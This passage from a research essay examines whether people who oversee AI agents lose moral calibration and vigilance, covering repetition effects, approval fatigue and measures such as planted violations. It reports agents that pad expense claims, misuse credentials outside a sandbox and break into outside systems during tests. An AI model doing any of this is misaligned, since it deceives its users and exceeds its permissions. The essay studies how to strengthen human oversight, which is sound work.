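Dishonesty research as a whole also has a poor record. *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* (Bartoš, 2024) analysed 286 test results from 99 articles and estimated a low replication rate. Of the 61 articles that contributed several results, 11 had results that looked too good to be true. Escalation is therefore a plausible hypothesis with mixed support, and it probably doesn't happen to everyone. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* reports that people who make excuses for a first unethical act may go on to worse ones, but that this is less likely among those who see being moral as an important part of their identity.

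If people tell bigger lies over time because their discomfort fades, those who delegate the lying to an agent may escalate less than those who lie in person. Someone who turns a dial towards "maximize profit" avoids much of the discomfort from the start, so she may begin with bigger lies but have little discomfort left to fade. A colleague who only reads the agent's claims tells no lies, so this escalation shouldn't affect him.

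### Redrawing the line

What people consider wrong can also depend on how common wrongdoing is around them. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change, meaning that people change what they include in a category as its members become rarer or more common. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues demonstrated it in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), using coloured dots, threatening faces and research ethics.

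In the ethics experiment, 84 Harvard students acted as members of a board that decides whether studies on people may go ahead. Each student approved or rejected 240 short proposals. The researchers knew from other people's earlier ratings which proposals most people found ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One unethical proposal was to ask participants to lick frozen faeces. An ambiguous one was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

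For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third. For the others, it started at a third and fell in steps to about 4 percent. As unethical proposals became rare, these students began to reject ambiguous ones they would have approved at the start. The students who saw a constant share judged ambiguous proposals the same way at the end as at the start.

Participants in the ethics experiment became stricter as unethical proposals became rarer. An amoral agent is more likely to make violations more common, in which case the same theory predicts leniency. Levari and colleagues tested an increase only with coloured dots. When they raised the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 percent, participants stopped calling some of the borderline dots blue. That experiment had 22 participants and involved no moral judgement. It is reasonable to guess that people would also become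 more lenient about ethics if they saw more unethical proposals, but the ethics experiment didn't test this.

The students may also have changed their decisions without changing their view of what is unethical. A board member who has approved 30 proposals in a row might feel that she isn't doing her job and look for something to reject. The dot experiments count against a fully deliberate change, because people still shifted when the researchers asked them to be consistent and paid them for it. Warning them that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the shift either. But the researchers didn't try these measures with the ethics proposals, where people may have more control over their decisions.

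The effect's reliability is also uncertain. In March 2026, a researcher reported on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page that he had reproduced the first dot experiment's results from the original data, but that a student he supervised had repeated the experiment online with new participants and failed to find the effect. One failed attempt doesn't refute seven studies, and online participants may pay less attention to a thousand dots than students in a laboratory do. An open-science group is using the same page to seek volunteers for a replication.

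### Where the predictions conflict

The table shows what each process predicts for someone who works with a misbehaving agent for months.

| Process | The agent's violations become commoner | The agent's violations become rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Moral repetition effect | Familiar violations seem less wrong | Familiar violations still seem less wrong than they did at first |
| Escalation | Her own cheating grows, if she takes part and profits | Her own cheating may still grow if she keeps taking part |
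| Prevalence-induced concept change | Borderline acts stop counting as violations | Borderline acts start counting as violations |

Suppose the company improves its agent, and the share of claims it pads falls from 30 in 100 in January to 4 in 100 by September. The employee has seen a great many invented dinners by then, so the repetition effect predicts that they will bother her less than in January. Concept change predicts that she will begin to object when the agent rounds an 18.60-euro fare up to 20, which she used to let pass. She could become more lenient about fraud and stricter about small overstatements at the same time, and a study that measured only one of these would reach the wrong conclusion about her standards.

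The two predictions contradict each other when an act is both borderline and familiar. If the agent has rounded up fares every week since January, repetition should make her more tolerant of rounding, while the growing rarity of serious fraud should make her less tolerant of it. We can't tell from either theory which effect would be stronger. The repetition effect is small, and Levari and colleagues didn't measure their effect on a comparable scale.

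If the agent gets worse, both theories predict leniency, so a study that only increased the number of violations couldn't tell them apart. A better experiment would keep the number of violations fixed and vary their share. One group could read 40 padded claims among 80, and another the same 40 among 800. If repetition matters, both groups should become equally tolerant of those 40. If the share matters, the first group should be more lenient about borderline claims. The second group would read ten times as much, so researchers would need to spread the work over more days to keep tiredness from affecting the result.

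### From headlines to machines

The moral repetition experiments mostly showed people the same description of the same act, whereas an AI agent may do different things wrong, such as misleading a supplier one day and copying a manager's signature the next. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to appear even when the descriptions of a wrongdoing vary, because people would get used to the wrongdoing as well as the wording, but they leave this for future tests.

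Varied wording may weaken the effect of repetition without removing it. Brady and Effron's supplementary experiment that found a difference of 1.87 points used three versions of the headline about each act. In another of their supplementary experiments, with 807 people, different social-media users shared an identical headline, and the difference was 3.09 points. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, and the gap between their results could be due to chance. In both, all the repeats were about the same event, so neither tested whether reading about one fraud makes people judge a different one less harshly.

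Identical repetition may be more realistic for software than for people. An expense agent that has learned to pad claims by 90 euros may write almost the same line about a client dinner every week, for every employee who uses it. Someone who sees those claims reads the same false excuse far more often than she would with human colleagues, who have to think up their own. The experiments are probably a better guide to routine padding than to an agent that keeps finding new ways to cheat.

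The wrongdoers in these experiments were people and companies, and people might react differently to a machine even at first. Zhang and colleagues found that people blame an AI less than a person for the same unfair treatment. If they are also less angry at the AI, repetition may change their judgement less because there is less anger to lose. But their first judgement would already be milder, so a small effect of repetition wouldn't mean that they judged machines strictly. On the other hand, public outrage can offset the dulling effect of repetition, and one company's expense software is unlikely to provoke it, so repetition might dull judgement more in such cases.

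Researchers could test this by adapting the text-message experiment, sending everyone the same misdeeds but attributing them to an AI agent for some people and to a human assistant for others. Some participants would get the same message each time, others reworded versions, and others a different misdeed of the same kind each time. A final group would get messages about an agent that refused to cheat. Everyone would then rate both familiar and new acts, by people and by machines, at the end and again a month later. Researchers could also ask half of the participants to judge by a written rule. If reasoning removes the effect for machine misconduct, as it did in Effron's experiments, the result would matter to people who review AI behaviour for a living.

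## Whether people who oversee AI lose calibration and vigilance

Suppose the company reassigns the employee to check the claims her colleagues file through the expense agent. She has seen hundreds of invented dinners and asked for some of them herself. She may now object to them less, be worse at spotting them, or read the claims less carefully, and the company would find it hard to tell which.

People who oversee AI systems mostly do one of three jobs. Raters score or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model on those ratings and comparisons, so a rater's leniency can end up in the model's behaviour. Transcript reviewers read records of what a model did, usually after software has picked out the suspicious ones. Approvers allow or refuse an agent's actions one at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this job in Claude Code, the company's coding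 agent, which by default asked users for permission before running commands or changing files.

No one could read every transcript that AI models produce. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. A person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review them at one minute each. An earlier, narrower search had missed the transcripts that contained one of the four known incidents. Human reviewers therefore depend on software to choose what they read, and they can't catch problems in transcripts it leaves out, however carefully they read the rest.

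### Three ways to miss more violations

Suppose the employee reviews 1,000 of the agent's actions, 10 of which are violations. In January she flags 90 percent of the violations and 5 percent of the other 990 actions. She misses one violation and raises about 50 false alarms, so only 9 of her roughly 59 flags, or 15 percent, are correct.

Signal detection theory assumes that each action gives her an impression of how suspicious it is. Her impressions of acceptable actions follow one bell curve, and her impressions of violations follow an equally wide curve further up the scale. She raises an alarm when an impression passes her criterion, the amount of evidence she requires. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent puts the criterion 1.64 standard deviations above the average acceptable action, and a catch rate of 90 percent puts it 1.28 below the average violation. The two averages are therefore about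 2.9 standard deviations apart. This distance is her sensitivity, or how well she can tell violations from acceptable actions.

Suppose her criterion for flagging an action rises by half a standard deviation, which makes her more lenient. She then flags only 1.6 percent of acceptable actions, so her false alarms fall from about 50 to 16. But she flags only 78 percent of violations, so she misses 2.2 of the ten on average instead of one.

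She could also miss 2.2 violations because her sensitivity had fallen by half a standard deviation, or because she had stopped paying attention and approved 13 percent of the actions without reading them. The table shows how her alarms would differ in each case.

| What has changed since January | Violations missed, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50 | 15% |
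| Higher criterion | 2.2 | 16 | 33% |
| Lower sensitivity, same false-alarm rate | 2.2 | 50 | 14% |
| 13% of actions approved unread | 2.2 | 43 | 15% |

A manager will think the higher criterion has improved the reviewer's work if he looks only at her alarms, a third of which are now correct, or at her total mistakes, which fall from about 50 to 18. But a reviewer who approved everything would make only 10 mistakes, so a lower total doesn't show that she is reviewing better.

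A higher criterion for flagging violations adds 1.2 misses and removes about 34 false alarms, so it reduces total harm unless a missed violation does at least 29 times as much harm as a false alarm. It may therefore make sense for catching padded taxi fares but be far too risky for overseeing an agent that can delete the company's records.

It also doesn't show that she has become more tolerant of wrongdoing. In January, 50 of her 59 alarms were wrong. Many of them probably annoyed a colleague, and nobody complained about the violation she missed, so she could easily have learned to raise fewer alarms. To find out whether her moral standard had also changed, the company would have to ask her how wrong the acts are, separately from whether she would flag them.

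#### When the model changes

A reviewer's criterion for flagging an action should also depend on how often the agent misbehaves, and a new model can change that rate within weeks. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent.

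The odds that a scenario contains a violation fall from 0.39 / 0.61 = 0.64 to 0.031 / 0.969 = 0.032, a twentyfold drop. To be equally sure of a violation, the employee would need evidence 20 times as strong. In the bell-curve model, this means raising her criterion by ln(20) / 2.93, or about one standard deviation. She would then miss 40 percent of violations instead of 10 percent. If she reviewed 1,000 such scenarios from each model, she would still miss fewer violations in total, about 12 compared with 39, because the new model commits so few.

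As serious acts became rare, prevalence-induced concept change would push her the other way, towards flagging borderline ones. The calculation can't show which tendency would be stronger. A company that compared only her alarm rates before and after the new model arrived couldn't tell whether she had changed or the model had.

### Approving without looking

Vigilance, or sustained attention to rare events, is hard to maintain even when nothing about the task is morally troubling. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its rare jumps of two steps instead of one. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour.

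Reliable machines can make it harder to stay vigilant. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1993 study in which Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitoring highly reliable automated systems detected few of the systems' failures. The researchers called this automation complacency. It is partly reasonable, because someone who has watched a system work 500 times has good reason to expect it to work again. The review also cites research in which people made fewer correct decisions with a highly reliable system that recommended what to do than with one that only supplied information.

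Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of people who approve an AI agent's actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

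The fall from 17 to 5 percent looks like fatigue, but the testers were far from alert even at the start, when they approved five in six of the commands. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest all along. They worked in a special environment where they had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

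Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they approved dangerous commands because they set a high bar for refusing, couldn't distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones, or weren't paying attention. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3 percent of all permission prompts. If the testers were similar, after 50 prompts they refused dangerous commands hardly more often than any others. That would suggest most of them were no longer reading the prompts.

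#### What experienced users do

In other usage data from Anthropic, new Claude Code users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of their sessions, according to The Decoder. Blockchain News reports that the share is over 40 percent among people with about 750 sessions, but that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often than new users, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent.

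Presumably some of these people have stopped paying attention, while others now supervise by letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The higher interruption rate fits the second group's behavior, but it may also arise because users who no longer get approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to refuse an action. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text, adds that the default setting requires approval of every action, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a setting they never liked. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

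Switching the prompts off is a deliberate choice, but approvers may be less aware of other lapses. The preliminary part of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 12 people who used AI in everyday life and found that they often didn't notice their own lapses in oversight.

Bad approval prompts also weaken oversight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak review by the user played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Even an attentive user can judge little from a prompt that shows only that the agent will run a script called setup.py.

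#### Asking people less often

If every request tires the approver, a system that asks about more actions can be less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a mathematical model of reviewers who tire, not an experiment on people. The refusal rates in Anthropic's experiment can illustrate it. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and asks the approver about all 500. On average, one dangerous action falls among the first 50 requests, where she catches 17 percent, and nine come later, where she catches 5 percent. She stops about 0.6 of the ten. If software passes on only the 20 most suspicious actions, including seven of the dangerous ones, she catches 17 percent of those seven, or about 1.2, even though she never sees the other three.

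Companies are moving toward asking people to approve fewer agent actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants to refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people, and that Perplexity and Anthropic call approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Anthropic began making its automated check the default in Claude Code in August 2026. People who approve fewer actions get less tired, but they also see less of what the agent normally does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overseers may eventually lose the skills and knowledge they need to judge an agent's work, which would lower their sensitivity.

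### Confidence without knowledge

Reviewers increasingly get help from AI, such as a summary of a long transcript or a suggested verdict. A reviewer is well calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right, and AI advice can very quickly make her confidence less accurate.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model. The researchers had chosen questions that the model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent.

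In one experiment, 812 people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question. Half of them earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
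| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Without AI, people's average confidence was close to the share of questions they answered correctly. With AI, they got fewer answers right, but their confidence was nearly twice as high when money was at stake and about two and a half times as high when it wasn't. The advice also increased their average loss from about 1 cent per question to about 6 cents.

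Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having an answer available lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. In signal detection terms, that would be a change in criterion. But the payments made answering worthwhile for anyone more than 50 percent sure, and people with AI were about 74 percent sure on average. They may have required as much certainty as they would have without AI and wrongly believed they had it. The researchers themselves list trust in the AI as one possible mechanism.

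Participants also had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Trusting a system that is usually right is sensible, and the experiments didn't test how people respond to one. They do show that people can't easily tell when a fluent answer is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found something similar with advice that was sometimes right. People rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.8 out of 7 when the AI's advice was correct and 5.7 when it was incorrect, and explaining the advice didn't change their confidence.

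For a transcript reviewer, the equivalent of "I don't know" is passing a case to someone else. If her software displays "no violation found" above every transcript, she may pass on fewer doubtful cases and feel surer about the rest. Letting her choose when to see the verdict might not help, because participants stopped answering "I don't know" whether they had to request the advice or it appeared automatically. Recording her own verdict before she sees the machine's might help more, though these experiments didn't test that. None of this concerns her moral standards, because the experiments used factual questions, such as the colour of a football shirt.

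### Moral judgement and felt responsibility

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually long study of moral judgement alongside a machine. For three months of command exercises, 62 American military cadets worked with either a robot or a human assistant, assigned at random. Both assistants gave the same support, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets. The cadets then had to choose, in a hypothetical war, among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians, from sacrificing all the soldiers (1) to sacrificing all the civilians (5).

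Cadets who had worked with the robot averaged 2.35 and those who had worked with a person averaged 2.20, a difference well within the range of chance. Three months with the robot therefore had no obvious effect on what they found acceptable. But the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a difference of half a point. The researchers also had no measurements from before the three months and no group without an assistant, so both groups could have changed in the same way. And the robot was helpful and did nothing wrong, so the study provides little evidence about amoral agents.

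The assistants' advice had a clearer effect. Each recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The robot and the human were equally persuasive. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 ended where they had started. These reversals suggest that the cadets hadn't settled on a new standard, and some may just have been deferring to a trusted assistant. A reviewer whose software recommends leniency in a borderline case might be just as easy to sway in either direction.

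Reviewers may also start with a lower standard for AI than for humans. *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that people respond less strongly to unethical decisions when an AI makes them than when a human does, partly because they see less capacity for thought and feeling in the AI. This doesn't show that anyone's standard falls over time, but it could still harm a company if an employee lets an AI agent do something she would have reported a colleague for.

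#### Feeling less responsible

Reviewers might also care less about violations because they feel that the machine, or the system as a whole, is in charge. Salatino and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment in which people's sense of control weakened as the automation took over more of the task. The researchers measured this indirectly by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its result, which seems shorter when people act deliberately.

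PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* reports that people felt less in control when an artificial character could act on the task, but not when it only watched. Yet an indirect measure of control rose in that experiment, which would normally indicate a stronger sense of control. Because the two measures conflict, it is hard to draw conclusions about responsibility from either. An approver works with a machine that can act, so she is in the situation where people felt less in control.

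Feeling responsible may not keep people alert. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving vehicles in which respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when operating such a vehicle, but those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of their surroundings. A reviewer can also believe that violations are her responsibility while she approves prompts without reading them carefully.

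#### Moderators and red-teamers

Content moderators, who decide which posts a platform removes, see more wrongdoing in a week than participants in most experiments see in total. Red-teamers also provoke the wrongdoing they see, by trying to make AI models misbehave so that developers can fix the faults. Researchers have mostly studied how moderation affects people's mental health, but distress doesn't show whether a moderator's judgement has become stricter or laxer. A distressed moderator might remove more posts to be safe, or skim them to avoid taking them in.

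Red-teamers and developers who approve an AI's work have different incentives. A red-teamer succeeds when the model does something wrong, so she has a reason to count borderline outputs as violations, while a developer who wants to finish a project has a reason to let them pass. If the two groups judge borderline outputs differently after a year, their incentives could explain the difference even if exposure had no effect. A useful study would follow new recruits in both jobs from their first day and compare their judgments of a fixed set of AI outputs with their judgments of wrongdoing by people outside work.

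### Why reviewers might hold steady

Unlike people who read upsetting headlines, reviewers expect misconduct and usually have written rules. The moral repetition effect disappeared when Effron asked people to judge by reason instead of emotion, which is roughly what reviewers do when they follow written rules. The employee may feel nothing when she sees the hundredth invented dinner and still flag it, just as a pathologist reports a tumour without being shocked.

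Rules still leave a good deal to judgement, however. *Oversight Has a Capacity* measured how far reviewers agreed on which of 125 agent actions were risky, and found moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If two reviewers would agree half the time by chance, that kappa means they agreed about 76 percent of the time. With that much disagreement, a reviewer's standards could drift considerably without anyone being able to say she had broken a rule.

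People also seem able to scrutinise an agent when a decision warrants it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans over taste rather than safety, but they must at least be reading them. This counts against the idea that working with agents makes people generally careless.

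Practice may even make reviewers stricter. People who believed their choices were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, and still did so in a later session, which is encouraging for raters in particular. But practice improves judgement only if people learn when they were wrong. An approver finds out at once when she refuses a harmless command, because her work stops, but she may never learn that she allowed a harmful one. She will therefore tend to refuse less with experience.

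### Checking the reviewers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several ways to keep overseers alert, including planting known errors, rotating people between tasks and re-examining past decisions. The evidence that such remedies work is uneven, and some are better at detecting a problem than fixing it.

**Planted violations** are the measurement with the most direct support. Testers missed 86 percent of the commands Anthropic planted, which the approval rate alone could not have shown. But a company needs many planted violations to measure a gradual change. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the employee's catch rate from 90 to 78 percent, it would have to plant about 150 before the change and 150 after it. If 1 action in 100 is a real violation, planting 150 among 15,000 actions doubles the rate of violations she sees. That might make her more alert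 than usual, in which case the test would overstate her usual catch rate, though this would matter little if the company kept planting violations permanently.

**Fixed reference cases** include acceptable and borderline actions as well as planted violations. The company mixes the same set into the reviewer's work every few months and compares her decisions. Because the cases stay the same when the model changes, the company can tell a change in her judgment from a change in the agent. Her decisions on the harmless cases show whether she has become less willing to flag anything (a higher criterion) or worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones (lower sensitivity). Reviewers agree only moderately about risk, so the borderline cases can show that her standard has shifted but not whether it has improved. She may also come to recognise the cases, and repetition alone makes a wrongdoing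 seem slightly less wrong, so some of them should be new cases that other reviewers have judged equally serious.

**Blind re-rating** has her judge old cases again without being told that she has seen them or what she decided. It measures how consistent her own judgments are. The company must draw the cases from everything she reviewed, not just from what she flagged. Many of her 59 alarms in January were for harmless actions that happened to look suspicious to her that day, and most of those would look harmless on a second reading even if her criterion hadn't changed.

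Rotation and shorter sessions should help if attention fades with time, but the experiment with planted commands suggests the gain would be limited. If breaks restored testers to their early-session performance, they would catch about 17 percent of dangerous commands instead of 5 percent. Better prompts might help more, given how much more often users push back on plans.

A **second reader** would greatly reduce missed violations if the two readers' mistakes were independent, but they probably aren't, because the same well-written excuse will convince both. If they were independent and either reader could raise an alarm, two people who each catch 90 percent of violations would together miss only 0.1 of the ten violations, but would raise about 97 false alarms. Under the same assumptions, two readers with the laxer September criterion would miss about 0.5 and raise about 31 false alarms, fewer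 of each than the employee working alone in January.

Anthropic's experiment provides a rough test of pairing a human reader with software. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands it blocked, but only 5 percent (6 of 116) of those it let through. Together, the software and the testers caught about 90 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89 percent for the software alone and about 14 percent for the testers alone.

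Money and accountability can also help a little. Among people with AI advice in one of the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, a reminder before each question that wrong answers would cost them money raised the share who declined to answer from 2 to 8 percent and the share of correct answers from 11 to 16 percent. Both shares remained well below those of people without AI.

These remedies mostly address attention and accuracy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also addresses motive, recommending that nobody oversee an agent if they benefit from having its output approved. Just as people cheat more when they can leave the method vague, a developer with a deadline can let the agent act unchecked and avoid learning how it did the job. The employee has a similar conflict of interest because she still files her own expenses through the agent. If she starts flagging invented client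 dinners, someone in finance may look at hers.
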